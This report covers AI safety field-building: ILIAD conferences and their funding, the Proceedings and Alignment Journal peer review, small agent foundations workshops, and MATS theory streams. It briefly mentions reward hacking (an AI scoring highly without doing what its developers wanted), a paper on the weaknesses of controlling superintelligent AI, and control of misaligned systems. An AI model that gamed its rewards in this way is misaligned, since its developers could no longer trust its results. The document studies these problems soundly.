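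Tickets have been free every year, and people who need it can ask for financial help with travel and lodging. For 2025 and 2026 the organisers added a warning that they might not be able to help everyone who asked. In 2024 ILIAD wrote that Lighthaven could house 60% of participants in shared rooms, which is 60 beds for 100 participants. If Lighthaven had the same number of beds in 2026, it could have housed only 30 to 40% of the 150 to 200 people planned, and the rest would have needed rooms elsewhere in Berkeley.

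### What a conference costs

Admission is free, so donors have to cover most of the cost. The largest known contribution to ODYSSEY came from Open Philanthropy, whose list of grants originally showed $200,000 for an "AI Safety Conference". A later version of the funder's description, updated in September 2025 and reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Epistea — AI Safety Conference*, puts the support at $326,630 in two grants. The update came after the conference, so the first amount may have been less than the event turned out to need.

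The money went to Epistea, an organisation in Prague. Epistea had offered in *Announcing a new organization* to act as a fiscal sponsor, a legal body that receives and manages money for other people's projects. The grant dates from March 2025, two months before Iliad started as an organisation, which is probably why the conference needed a sponsor.

If 100 people attended, the grants came to about $3,270 per person, or roughly $650 per person per day. If 120 attended, they came to about $2,720 per person. A single MATS fellow receives a stipend of $19,200 for 12 weeks of work, nearly six times the higher figure.

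This estimate leaves out what attendees and their employers spent on travel and lodging, any other donations, and earlier support for the venue. Open Philanthropy gave Lightcone $4.5 million in general support in September 2022 and $3 million in October 2023, and some of that may have reduced what ILIAD had to pay for Lighthaven. But the organisers may have spent part of the conference grants on something other than the five-day event, such as the Proceedings.

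The most important omission is probably the participants' time. One hundred people at a five-day conference spend 500 working days there, or about two years of one person's work. That is a lot for a field in which some research agendas have only a handful of full-time researchers. The conference could still be worth that time if it keeps a few of them from spending a year on an idea that someone in another field already knows is wrong.

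### From a conference to an organisation

Iliad, the organisation that now runs the conference, started in May 2025, nine months after the first conference and a month after the announcement of the second. Gietelink Oldenziel, who had helped to announce the first conference, became Iliad's executive director. By late summer 2026 the organisation had about 15 to 20 full-time staff in operations and research.

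In a 2026 call for staff, Iliad described itself as a non-profit that runs several conferences, a taught course and a research fellowship. It also has its own research team and helps to set up new research organisations and an academic journal. The conference has become a way into these programs. Iliad scheduled a three-week course at Lighthaven to begin immediately after AENEID, so that people who came to Berkeley for the conference could stay for the course. About 37 people took the August course.

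Iliad's director of education wrote in a job advertisement that the organisation was "a chaotic place", where priorities, job descriptions and reporting lines change quickly and management practices were in "a constant struggle" to keep up with the arrival of new staff. The director presented this partly as an attraction for people who like to act before there is a complete plan. It is also a risk for theorists who rely on Iliad. Organisers can improvise some of a conference, and more of an unconference, but people who have left a job for a fellowship need the organisation to still exist the next year.

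The advertisement's reason for the hurry was that AI companies plan to build vastly more capable systems within a few years. Soares and Yudkowsky had also expected rapid progress, and concluded that agent foundations was unlikely to produce significant results in time. Iliad has responded to the same prospect by trying to do theory faster and with more people. In 2026 it was also recruiting engineers to automate parts of its research. Successful automation could let a few more good theorists achieve much more than they could otherwise, but without it, MIRI's objection about time still applies regardless of how many people come to Lighthaven.

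## Did the Proceedings of ILIAD give theory papers a useful review?

The Proceedings of ILIAD publishes peer-reviewed papers from the conference and has had two issues, for 2024 and 2025. The first was slow, and many papers went to reviewers who did not know the subject. The second seems to have gone better, and its reviewers wrote some frank and informative summaries. But almost everything known about the results comes from people who ran the Proceedings, and they have not published evidence that review improved the papers.

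### Why theorists had nowhere to send a paper

The founders of the Alignment Journal, which grew out of the Proceedings, compared the places where a theorist could publish. In their view, machine learning conferences rush their reviewers and overvalue short-term gains in what AI systems can do. Older academic journals are slow, and their editors often don't know the alignment literature, so they may not see why a problem matters. A workshop paper does little for an academic career. Posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, appear at once, and a few get close scrutiny, but most never get a careful reading from an expert.

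ILIAD acknowledged in 2025 that academics and alignment researchers had also formed low opinions of each other. Some academics think alignment researchers are sloppy, reinvent known results and avoid the strongest criticism of their ideas. Some alignment researchers think academics are slow, too impressed by credentials, and reluctant to face the hard problems or publicly criticise misleading work. The organisers saw substantial truth in many of these complaints but thought they were often aimed at the wrong targets. A good review could help with both sets of complaints. For example, a probability theorist might tell an author that a theorem is 50 years old, and an alignment researcher might point out that it assumes away the difficult part of the problem.

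The organisers took their plan from fields such as game theory and cybernetics, which they believed had benefited from a first conference followed by a journal. Several people warned them that it would be an enormous amount of work.

### The first issue

ILIAD released nine workshop papers in April 2025, about eight months after the conference. The organisers called the delay "silly" and said it should be two months at most.

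They had asked everyone who submitted a paper to review two others, assigned at random. This produced enough reviewers, but people often had to judge work outside their expertise. If the papers had come equally from the four technical subjects that had their own tracks in 2024, a paper would have had a better than even chance of getting no reviewer from its own subject. A reviewer from another subject can say whether the introduction makes sense, which is useful at a conference meant to connect several fields, but will struggle to tell whether a result is new or whether a proof has a gap.

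The organisers also found it hard to apply a consistent standard, and the work was a burden because they had other priorities. Their main worry had been that too few people would submit, but enough did. They judged the overall quality to be good but did not say how many papers they turned down, so it is hard to know how selective they were.

### The rules for the second issue

For 2025, the organisers started from the idea that researchers' time is the scarce resource. A careful review can take days, but a journal's readers usually learn only that the paper passed.

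Authors could submit a paper in any format, including Microsoft Word. The editors would convert only accepted papers for the web, so nobody would spend time formatting rejected ones. Submissions would be public during review, and other researchers could read them immediately, as they would on a forum. Anyone could also send the editor an unsolicited review, so the person thinking hardest about a topic could contribute even if the editor didn't know of them.

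The editors recruited other reviewers themselves. Each reviewer would write a first report anonymously, then see the other reports and discuss the paper privately with the authors, the editor and the other reviewers. Privacy may make it easier for a junior researcher to say that a well-known colleague's proof fails, especially if the two will meet at the same conference every summer, but it also prevents readers from seeing the discussion.

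Reviewer abstracts were meant to give readers some of that information back. For each accepted paper, one reviewer would write a second abstract, published beside the authors' own. The reviewer could draw on the whole discussion and was instructed to cover caveats, strengths, weaknesses and the paper's relation to earlier work, and to describe any deficiency explicitly instead of just calling something weak. The authors had to accept the text, and any reviewer could choose to sign it.

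The organisers offered about $200 for a useful review, about $400 for an unusually good one, and another $100 for the reviewer abstract. A negative review would earn as much as a positive one. The organisers hoped the payments would make reviewers faster and more thorough, although they knew that money can distort motives.

The soft deadline for papers was June 25, and the conference opened on August 25. *Announcing ILIAD2* had promised featured talks to authors with provisional acceptances, so the editors had only two months to make at least provisional decisions.

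The Proceedings was "non-archival", so authors could publish the same work elsewhere before or afterwards, as long as they did not have it under review at two journals at once. A young academic could try the new venue without giving up the chance of a better-known one. But a non-archival publication counts for less on a job application.

Jess Riedel, who ran the Proceedings with Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, said in the comments that they would choose what to review by asking whether a topic was worth studying and whether another venue could review it substantially better. This excluded most work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, because good journals already accepted it. But Riedel said they would love to see a paper that merely collected and compared definitions of "agent". Riedel preferred an imperfect review of a worthwhile paper to no review, since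 the reviewers could state their uncertainty in the abstract.

### What happened in 2025

In April 2025, before the deadline, the organisers estimated the size of the Proceedings at about 25 submissions. The conference home page, as preserved in Longterm Wiki, later linked to the public list of papers. A year later, the founders of the Alignment Journal, including Riedel, described the results but did not give the final number of submissions or acceptances, or say how long the whole process had taken.

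They reported that the first reviews arrived promptly, but that reviewers were slow to continue the discussion after the conference. They could not tell whether the first reviews were prompt because of the offer of money or the conference deadline. The deadline seems the simpler explanation, because reviewers slowed down once it had passed, even though they had not yet been paid.

The founders estimated the cost at $850 per paper: two and a half reviews at an average of $300 each, plus $100 for the reviewer abstract. Reviewing 25 papers would cost about $21,000, or roughly 6% of the $326,630 in grants for the conference. But by April 2026, more than seven months after the conference, the founders had neither paid the reviewers nor asked them what they thought of the scheme. The trial therefore provides little evidence on whether payment works, and reviewers who are still waiting to be paid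 may be less willing to help next time.

The reviewer abstracts are better evidence. The organisers had feared disputes between authors and reviewers, but there were very few. The organisers published three of the abstracts, for papers on very different subjects.

John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson studied when a very wide neural network with random weights behaves like a random function. Each neuron applies a simple rule, called an activation function, to its input. Dunbar and Aaronson showed that the network's outputs are nearly independent exactly when this function is nonlinear and its average is zero for inputs drawn from a standard bell curve. ReLU, a popular activation function, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its average is about 0.4, so it doesn't meet this condition unless the designer subtracts that amount from its output.

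The paper connected this to a conjecture from the Alignment Research Center that if a network has a very unlikely property, there should be a short explanation for it. For example, suppose a network has 1,024 possible inputs and five outputs. If each output were positive or negative at random, the probability that no input makes all five negative would be less than one in 100 trillion. If the network has this property anyway, the conjecture implies that something in its structure explains why. The anonymous reviewer called the theorem a fairly straightforward extension of known results, though a useful one. The abstract did not include this assessment, which helps a specialist decide how closely to read the proof.

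Aryeh Brill's paper is about why AI systems improve as they get larger. In Brill's mathematical model, a system can divide its limited capacity between circuits for particular tasks and circuits that take up more capacity but help with every task. General abilities appear suddenly once the system passes a certain size. The reviewer, Rif A. Saurous, pointed out that the model describes only the best way to divide the capacity and doesn't include learning. Saurous added that the paper did not explain why the jump occurs, and that it was unclear which parameter values were realistic. Someone who read only Brill's abstract could easily have taken the jump for a prediction about real systems.

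Daniel Herrmann reviewed a paper in which Abram Demski asked when an agent would choose to keep its own decision theory. Herrmann recommended it to people interested in comparing decision theories, but warned that the theorems depend on strong assumptions and that mathematicians might find the proofs anticlimactic. Herrmann had led the agent foundations track at the 2024 conference. In a field this small, a qualified reviewer will often know the author, but readers can at least take that into account when the abstract is signed.

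The founders chose these examples to show the value of the idea, so the other abstracts may not be as good. The examples also can't show whether the reviewers found mistakes or made the papers clearer. To find out, someone would have to compare the submitted and final versions.

### From the Proceedings to a journal

The Proceedings seem to have had no issue for the 2026 conference. By then Riedel was building a permanent journal with Dan MacKinlay, a former research scientist at Australia's national science agency. MacKinlay and Riedel (2026) announced it in *An Alignment Journal* and admitted that it could fail, waste researchers' time or become a bottleneck for people chasing status. Iliad helps run the journal, and Iliad's parent organisation, Principles of Intelligence, is its legal sponsor. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund is paying for the first year.

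| | Proceedings, 2025 issue | Alignment Journal |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | Before the yearly conference | At any time |
| Target for review | Two months | About one month from submission to publication, eventually |
| Pay per review | About $200–400, plus $100 for the abstract | $500–2,000 in the April 2026 plan |
| Reviewer's abstract | Yes | Yes, now called a review summary |
| Same work in another journal | Allowed | Not allowed, but authors must post a preprint |

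The founders gave up non-archival status because academics respect archival publications more, although they expected some authors would not want to commit their work to a new journal. They also recruited a strong board to gain academic respect. Its eight senior editors include Vanessa Kosoy and Daniel Murfet, both of whom ILIAD had announced as speakers in 2024. Its seven advisers include Aaronson, Paul Christiano and Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026.

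One payment scheme the founders proposed would give a reviewer $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review, and another $100 for each week the review arrived before a four-week deadline. An ordinary review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. An excellent one delivered two weeks early would earn $1,200, plus $300 if the reviewer also wrote the abstract. But the speed bonus applies only to the first report, which was already prompt in 2025, and not to the discussion afterwards, which was slow. Some reviewers cannot take the money, including most government employees, such as UK AISI staff. The founders planned to let them direct it to charity, but recognised that this was a much weaker incentive.

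AI may change what these payments are worth. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that AI-generated reviews were better than unusually good reviews by well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. The journal's founders had already decided to let reviewers use language models freely, and were considering giving reviewers a specialised AI report, at $30 to $50 per paper, once the reviewers had written their own. The founders thought it reasonable to spend about $3,000 per paper on human reviewers, but that will be hard to justify if the AI report is better. It may still be worth paying people to decide which papers deserve attention and to put their names to those decisions.

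In September 2026 the Alignment Journal began to invite papers, and in October MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that it was open to everyone. On October 22 its home page listed four papers under review. One extends a theorem that any sufficiently general and capable agent must contain a model of its world. Another surveys the weaknesses of proposed methods for controlling superintelligent AI. The four papers needed nine reviewers in total and had three. That shortage is not alarming for a journal that had just opened, but the journal can't complete a review in one month if it takes weeks to find the reviewers.

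The journal may also be a poor fit for the most philosophical part of agent foundations. After the first announcement, a reader argued that most of the key questions in alignment are philosophical, and asked whether the journal would take speculative work that was not yet clear even to its author. The founders replied that even a slight appearance of softness could hurt a new technical journal, though they did not want to exclude work that mattered. The scope they published in September includes moral philosophy and failed attempts at formalisation, but requires conceptual arguments to be "precise enough to be wrong". Much of what Nate Soares called deconfusion happens before ideas can meet that standard, so theorists will still need forums and conversations for their early work.

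## What do small agent foundations workshops add?

A theorist may have to explain a half-formed idea several times, to people who already know the background, before it is precise enough for a journal. The agent foundations conferences at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) in Pittsburgh bring together about 35 people with that background for five days. Each is roughly a fifth of the size Iliad planned for its 2026 conference and concentrates on one of that conference's subjects.

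### The meetings at Carnegie Mellon

The 2025 meeting ran from March 3 to 7. *Agent Foundations 2025 at CMU* announced talks, breakout sessions and other activities. Applicants could offer to give a talk, and the organisers strongly encouraged them to send papers by February 17. They could also submit these papers elsewhere. The two weeks between the deadline and the meeting gave participants enough time to read a draft, but were much too short for the kind of review that the Proceedings of ILIAD attempted.

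In December 2025, David Udell, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Matthias Dellago and a fourth author announced that the third Iliad meeting would take place on March 2–6, 2026. They did not say when the first was held, but one reader of the 2025 announcement looked forward to the event because "the 2023 conference was great". The series therefore probably began in 2023 and skipped 2024.

Neither announcement names any speakers or a host department or professor, so CMU may only have provided the rooms. A host in the philosophy or computer science department would be more useful, because that person could send students to the talks and keep a seminar going between meetings.

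### What the participants discuss

The organisers listed 17 possible topics in 2025 and six broader ones in 2026. Most of them belong to five areas.

Decision theory is the study of what makes a choice rational. The main theories can recommend different choices when one agent's choice is linked to another's. Suppose two copies of the same program are in separate rooms, and each can either take $1 for itself or have $10 sent to the other. In causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its choice will cause. Neither copy's choice affects the other's, so each takes the $1. In evidential decision theory, an agent also treats its choice as evidence, and a copy that sends the money has good reason to think the other will do the same. In logical decision theory, a copy reasons that the same calculation is running in both rooms, so it is in effect choosing for both. Under both of these theories,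 each copy sends the money and ends up with $10.

Some theorists apply similar reasoning to agents that cannot communicate but can predict each other's behaviour, and call cooperation between them "acausal trade". The 2025 announcement jokingly advised participants to "never give in to acausal blackmail". The joke is based on a serious argument that a blackmailer has nothing to gain by threatening a victim if it can predict that the victim will never give in.

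Embedded agency raises a further problem, which the 2025 list calls "logical counterfactuals". An agent that is part of the world it reasons about might know its own code and be able to prove that it will send the money. It then has trouble working out what would happen if it took the $1 instead, because that assumption contradicts a mathematical fact, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction.

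The Alignment Forum's *Agent Foundations* page describes logical uncertainty as arising when a mind "does not know all of the implications of its beliefs". Scott Garrabrant studied it in his work on the digits of π. It also matters for decisions, since an agent that is still deciding does not yet know what its own program will output.

The problem of abstraction is to determine which details a mind can ignore and still predict what it cares about. To heat a room, for example, a person needs to know the temperature of the air but not the position of every molecule. An AI system's abstractions can change as it learns, which can lead to what theorists call an ontological crisis. If its developers defined its goal in terms of solid objects and it later describes the world only in terms of quantum fields, it has to work out what the goal now refers to.

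Bounded reasoning is reasoning with limited time and memory. A chess program with one second per move may do better with a rough rule than with a perfect analysis it cannot finish, so theorists look for the best program for a given machine instead of the best possible move. Another approach, infra-Bayesianism, deals with agents that cannot describe their whole environment accurately. Such an agent works with a range of probabilities instead of a single one and prepares for the worst case within that range.

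### What changes with 35 people

At the 35-person meeting at CMU, most pairs of participants could talk at some point during the week, especially since the organisers served lunch and dinner every day. Most pairs could not do so at a conference of 120, a plausible size for the first two ILIAD conferences. If everyone talked to everyone else for half an hour, each person would spend 17 hours in conversation at the smaller meeting, or about three and a half hours a day, and almost 60 hours at the larger one, or about 12 hours a day.

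This matters most when people don't know in advance whom to talk to. Suppose three people at a meeting could help a logician with her problem, and she has time for 20 proper conversations with people she picks at random. Her chance of talking to at least one of the three is 94% if 35 people attend, including her, and 43% if 120 do.

But a larger conference may also attract more people who can help. If ten of the 120 could help, her chance would rise to 85%. She could improve it further by reading the titles on the session grid or by offering a session on her problem and seeing who came. The small workshop's advantage therefore depends heavily on whether its organisers choose people with closely related interests, since thirty-five people picked at random from ILIAD would be much less useful to her.

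Small meetings also make it easier to talk with the same person several times. In *Research Reflections*, Abram Demski recalled that several discussions with Cole Wyeth at CMU in 2025 brought their views closer together, and that they stayed in contact. His other important conversation there was with Garrabrant and led to a paper. It followed a talk that Demski had been giving in roughly the same form for a year. He wrote that the discussion was not so different from earlier ones, but this time it felt concrete enough to act on.

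Demski had known Garrabrant since 2013, so the workshop did not introduce them. It may have given them enough uninterrupted time, or Demski's ideas may already have been ready. He doesn't say which, and one participant's recollection would not be enough to establish it.

### Who is missing

When Iliad announced the 2026 meeting, a student who lived nearby asked whether they could apply or just turn up, despite having nothing to contribute. Iliad encouraged the student to apply through the same form as everyone else but warned that space was limited. Small workshops have little room for newcomers. Giving them a fifth of the places would admit seven to a workshop of 35, compared with 35 to a conference of 175. Each newcomer would also take the place of a specialist whom the others had come to see.

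Travel narrows the group further. Participants had to pay their own way in 2025. The organisers closed applications only five weeks before that year's meeting and seven weeks before the 2026 one, so a researcher abroad might not get a visa in time.

People who don't attend have few ways to catch up. One reader asked whether the organisers would record the 2025 sessions, and nobody answered in the comments. The same problem came up in *What's next for the field of agent foundations*, a 2023 discussion. One contributor knew of no good introduction that made a common-sense case for why basic research into agency could reduce the risks from powerful AI. Another had given a talk making roughly that case at a workshop during a conference on artificial life, but thought nobody had recorded it. The slides still existed but made little sense on their own.

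A group of specialists may also share the same blind spots. Of the 17 topics in 2025, only "inner alignment and mesa-optimization" is mainly about how training can give an AI system the wrong goals. A specialist in singular learning theory might object during a session on agents at ILIAD that real neural networks don't learn the way the speaker assumes, but such an objection is less likely at CMU. The risk of shared blind spots also makes it harder to interpret Demski's feeling, in the weeks after the 2025 meeting, that his usual colleagues' ideas were converging. They may have been approaching the same truth from different directions, but people who talk to one another this often could also come to agree without being right.

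### A summit for two fields and a retreat for beginners

Two other small meetings are documented much more fully. Hirsh's *Finding the Right Abstractions Summit Summary* describes an online meeting in May 2021 between AI safety researchers and category theorists, who study mathematical objects through their relationships to one another. *Reflections from Ooty retreat 2.0* is the organisers' account of a week in the hills of southern India in June 2025.

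| | Agent Foundations 2025 | Finding the Right Abstractions, 2021 | Ooty retreat, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Research within one field | Contact between two fields | Building a local community |
| Size | 30–40 people | 14 lectures; attendance not given | 15 people, from 25 applicants |
| Time | 5 days | Six 3-hour sessions over three weeks | 7 days |
| Cost to the participant | Travel and lodging | None for travel | About $35, including meals |
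| Reported results | One participant's account of useful discussions | Lecture videos, new contacts, ideas for future work | Six projects or activities that continued afterwards |

The 2021 summit grew out of exchanges between MIRI and the Topos Institute, which works on applied category theory. David Spivak of Topos organised it with Andrew Critch and Garrabrant, and the Long-Term Future Fund paid for it. Participants moved small figures around a two-dimensional map and could talk by video to anyone whose figure was nearby. Lectures lasted 20 or 40 minutes, with at most three a day, so they took up no more than about nine of the 18 scheduled hours. A moderator ran exercises in some of the remaining time, such as planning small steps that would make participants more likely to keep working together. One small group kept talking for more than five hours after the day's last lecture.

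Joseph Hirsh, a category theorist whom the organisers brought in to record the event, noticed that in many conversations a safety researcher would propose a way to tackle a problem and someone, usually a category theorist, would question the concept behind it. When safety researchers talked about controlling AI, for instance, a category theorist might ask whether a thermostat controls the temperature of a room or the temperature controls the thermostat. Hirsh sympathised with the category theorists but admitted it must be frustrating to be "heckled in this way" while working on something urgent.

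Hirsh argued that such questions can lead to progress, and gave Russell's paradox as an example. If every description defines a set, then there is a set of all sets that do not contain themselves, and it contains itself exactly when it doesn't. Mathematicians resolved the paradox by dropping the assumption that every description defines a set and specifying how new sets may be built from old ones. Theorists might likewise replace vague assumptions about truth or control with a structure that serves the same purpose.

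Garrabrant's lecture on finite factored sets came closest to doing this. In Judea Pearl's standard approach to causation, a researcher first chooses the variables and then asks which cause which. But there is often more than one way to choose them. For example, the result of two coin tosses can be described by how each coin landed, or by how the first landed and whether the two match. Garrabrant made the choice of variables part of the mathematics, and could still prove from certain kinds of statistical data that one thing causes another.

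In most of the conversations Hirsh heard, however, the category theorists did not offer tools for the safety researchers' problems. Hirsh thought the summit was very successful at bringing the two groups together, and suggested another to test whether any of the abstractions worked. That is a reasonable judgement about a first meeting, but Hirsh was working for the organisers and named no joint project. The summit may have mattered more for the people it brought together. Garrabrant, John Wentworth and Gietelink Oldenziel all lectured there, and all three had public roles in the first ILIAD conference three years later.

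Even in small groups, some participants struggled to be heard. Some politely muted their microphones between remarks, and Hirsh often saw people who had stayed unmuted talk over them when they tried to speak. Muting was strongly correlated with gender. In other groups, two people took over the conversation while everyone else listened.

The Ooty retreat focused mainly on gradual disempowerment instead, the worry that people could lose their economic and political influence as AI systems take over their roles. The schedule included introductory talks on machine learning and AI safety, debates, forecasting sessions, hikes and meditation. Participants also built software, including a timer to stop anyone from talking for too long. The work closest to theory was Aditya Adiga's program for mapping a conversation as it happened, which Adiga hoped to develop into a way of extracting formal definitions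 from researchers' discussions.

The organisers reported that six projects or activities continued after the retreat, including a crisis simulation game and weekend meetups in Bangalore. They also reported, without giving figures, that participants surveyed halfway through found the week highly useful compared with what they would otherwise have done.

The organisers reported that because they had set no technical prerequisites, speakers kept returning to basic concepts, which slowed down experienced participants, while the more advanced discussions shut out beginners. They concluded that next time they should either require some background or offer parallel tracks and pair newcomers with experienced people. But two tracks for 15 people would leave seven or eight in each, and even a workshop of 35 would lose much of its advantage if it split in half.

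## What became of the theory streams in MATS?

MATS takes the kind of newcomer that small workshops rarely have room for. It began in late 2021 as a way to get more people working on alignment theory, and has since grown to cover all of AI safety. Theory is now one of seven tracks, and most of its streams are not about agent foundations.

### From application to extension

In the early cohorts, each mentor tested the applicants for their own stream. *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*, the announcement for the second cohort, told applicants to answer questions from every mentor they wanted to work with. (SERI, the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, ran the program at first.) The organisers thought mentors' time was the scarcest resource, so they would rather risk turning away a strong applicant than admit a weak one. Successful applicants read about a research agenda for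 four weeks, at about 10 hours a week, and then spent two weeks on a trial project. If that went well, they came to Berkeley for eight weeks.

Mentors used this freedom very differently. In winter 2023–24, the strictest accepted 2.6% of their applicants and the least strict accepted 33%. One mentor in the previous cohort accepted nobody.

For summer 2026, MATS took over the first stages of selection. A language model screened out applicants who clearly fell short and scored the rest against written criteria. Those who did well enough could then apply to particular streams, which ranked them. In the experimental track, research skills made up half of the score, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%. Mathematics was a fifth of technical execution, so it counted for 7% of the total. The theory track may have used different weights, but a mathematician applying to an experimental stream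 was at a clear disadvantage.

The main program lasts 10 to 12 weeks, mostly in Berkeley, with a smaller group in London. MATS tells fellows to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor. A research manager also meets most fellows weekly to help with planning and obstacles. Fellows traditionally write a research plan halfway through and present their work at a symposium at the end. In winter 2023–24, the plan had to identify a risk from AI, explain how the project would reduce it, and list specific outputs. These requirements suit an experiment better than a search for the right definition, because a theorist may not know by week five what kind of result to expect.

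Fellows' experience can vary a lot between the current theory streams. Abram Demski's stream studies when one reasoner with limited computing power should come to trust another, which is close to his work on tiling agents. By default, he meets each fellow for an hour a week and holds a weekly two-hour group meeting that outside collaborators may join. His fellows therefore spend about 3 of 40 working hours with him and have to be able to work alone. Fellows at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) get something close to a junior research job. They work in its Berkeley offices and see their mentor for one to three hours a week, but they typically spend about a quarter of their time working with other researchers or learning about their research.

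Demski's rule of thumb, according to MATS, is that an applicant's fit is roughly proportional to their philosophical skill multiplied by their mathematical skill. On a ten-point scale, someone with a five in both (25) would fit better than someone with a nine in one and a two in the other (18). He would still consider a philosopher who knew almost no mathematics, though they would probably struggle to produce or check proofs. A mathematician with no philosophy might not see which theorems would be useful.

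About two weeks after the main program, fellows can begin a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. In recent cohorts, MATS has accepted roughly 80% of applicants for the extension. Theorists probably need the extra time most, and MATS expects many of them to keep refining their results after the program. Scott Garrabrant, after almost two years of thinking about the subject, needed another 11 months to get from an algorithm that passed the Benford test to the core of logical induction. Work of that length wouldn't fit in the 12-week main program, but it might fit in a year's extension.

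The early extensions were less generous, lasting about four months, and fellows usually had to find their own funding, typically from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy. In August 2026 MATS also opened applications for a residency of 6 to 24 months for researchers with an ambitious agenda. The residency would suit a theorist well, although MATS's example problems were the oversight of very capable systems, safety evaluations and the safety of AI agents.

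### The theory mentors

The first cohort, in winter 2021–22, had a single mentor, Evan Hubinger, then a researcher at MIRI. In a work trial, each participant took an existing piece of research, usually a forum post that Hubinger had picked, and wrote a clearer and fuller version. The organisers gave the participants shared offices and housing. The organisers also reported promising collaborations on theory and hoped to build "a strong alignment theory community" in Berkeley.

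More theorists joined as mentors over the next two years. According to MATS's *Summer 2022*, the second cohort had 31 fellows and 7 mentors, including John Wentworth. The third cohort was the high point for agent foundations. Its announcement, *SERI MATS Program*, named Wentworth, Nate Soares, Vanessa Kosoy and Andrew Critch, among others.

| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Mentors known mainly for theory |
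|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | John Wentworth |
| Winter 2022–23 | 58 | 17 | Wentworth, Nate Soares, Vanessa Kosoy, Andrew Critch, Vivek Hebbar |
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | Wentworth, Hebbar |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 | Kosoy, Jesse Hoogland, Daniel Murfet, Caspar Oesterheld, Francis Rhys Ward |
| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | Abram Demski and researchers at ARC, among others |

The last column is a judgement, since some people, such as Hubinger, did both conceptual and experimental work. MATS's totals don't show how many fellows each theorist had. Mentors averaged 4.4 fellows each in summer 2022 and 1.2 in summer 2026, but the later figure is low partly because many mentors now share a stream. In winter 2023–24 MATS could not afford as many fellows as its mentors wanted, so it set each mentor's number of places by how valuable it thought one more fellow would be.

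One fellow from Kosoy's winter 2022–23 stream went on to a long-term position working on the learning-theoretic agenda. Perhaps three people work on that agenda full time, so one recruit could be a third of the total. Kosoy joined the winter 2023–24 cohort late, after MATS had announced its mentors. A separate internship Kosoy had planned in Israel was on hold because of the war.

Wentworth mentored in three cohorts in a row, more than any other theorist in the table. He later turned to the question of whom the field should recruit.

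The theory track has changed quickly since then. The seven theory streams MATS listed in May 2026 included Demski's, ARC's and one on singular learning theory, but also Lee Sharkey's work on reverse-engineering neural networks and a stream on improving how people reason and make decisions together. By late September, when the autumn program began, there were eight streams. Only Demski's, ARC's and one on the moral status of AI systems remained from the May list.

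The five new streams use very different methods:

- Paul Riechers and Adam Shai apply computational mechanics to neural networks. A network that has only learned to predict the next word seems to keep an internal map of what an ideal observer would believe about the source of the text, and they want to know what else it builds in this way.
- Another stream builds simplified mathematical models of training, to explain problems such as reward hacking, in which an AI system gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted.
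- A stream on proof systems studies when an AI system could prove that its answer is correct. In complexity theory, a weak checker can sometimes verify a very long calculation by asking a few random questions about it.
- A stream on multi-agent intelligence looks for a theory of agents that model, threaten or merge with one another.
- The last aims to make AI systems better at arguments that nobody can easily check, including arguments about acausal trade.

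Only Demski's stream is labelled agent foundations, though the multi-agent stream covers similar questions. The turnover in streams gives applicants more choice over the years, but someone who spends six months preparing for a particular stream may find that it is no longer offered.

### How theory became a small part of the program

Five of MATS's 17 mentors were theorists in winter 2022–23, and two of 15 were the next summer. According to MATS's *Summer 2023*, about a third of that summer's projects were evaluations or demonstrations of what AI systems can do, and a fifth were on interpretability. The rest were divided among agent foundations and several other subjects. The next winter more mentors had a theoretical background, but MATS's *Winter 2024* lists the research areas as interpretability, evaluations, scalable oversight and control (ways to use an AI system safely even if it is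 misaligned). After that cohort, MATS decided that it had too much interpretability research and planned to replace some of it with evaluations, oversight and control research rather than theory.

The way MATS chooses mentors helps explain this. It aims for a varied set of "research bets", in case some agendas fail. For each possible mentor, it considers how much the agenda would reduce the risk of catastrophe, what trusted experts think of it, and its "exploration value", including whether it could lead to a new paradigm if the field turned out to need one. An organiser who expects most progress to come from experiments could still give theory a few places on this basis, but would have little reason to add more each time the program grew.

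There may also be too few theorists available to mentor. For summer 2025, MATS received applications from 115 possible mentors and ended up with 57. AI companies employ more and more people who could supervise an experiment, but only a handful of people can supervise work on the learning-theoretic agenda. Even if MATS had never turned a theorist away, the same five theorists mentoring in every cohort would have gone from 29% of 17 mentors to 5% of 100.

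MIRI's withdrawal then removed the most obvious employer for theory fellows. A commenter on *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* regretted that Vivek Hebbar, Jeremy Gillen, Peter Barnett, James Lucassen and Thomas Kwa would not be continuing their "empirical agent foundations" work at MIRI. The commenter was also excited about MIRI's new work on technical governance, which covers the technical questions behind AI policy. Barnett and another MATS alum, Lisa Thiergart, had moved to that work.

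The program's name changed in the same way, but more slowly. In 2022 it was "ML Alignment Theory Scholars", which described people who studied alignment theory. By the end of 2023 the organisers had added an ampersand, and "ML Alignment & Theory Scholars" made theory sound like a separate subject. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025), an advertisement for an interpretability stream, still used that version on November 24, 2025. A 2026 analysis of alumni gives the name as "Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security". The organisers therefore probably dropped "Theory" from the full name between those two dates, although the advertisement could have been using an old name. MATS kept the theory track, but according to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*, it added two other tracks in autumn 2026.

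### What the alumni surveys can tell us about theorists

MATS has surveyed its alumni at least twice. The first survey is more useful for theory because it covered the first four cohorts, from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, when Wentworth and Soares were mentors. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024), written for MATS under a pseudonym, reported answers from 72 people, or 46% of the alumni of those cohorts. Of the respondents, 49% had a job or internship in alignment and another 29% did alignment research independently. Sixty-eight percent had published alignment research, most often as a LessWrong post, and 63% had met a research collaborator through MATS.

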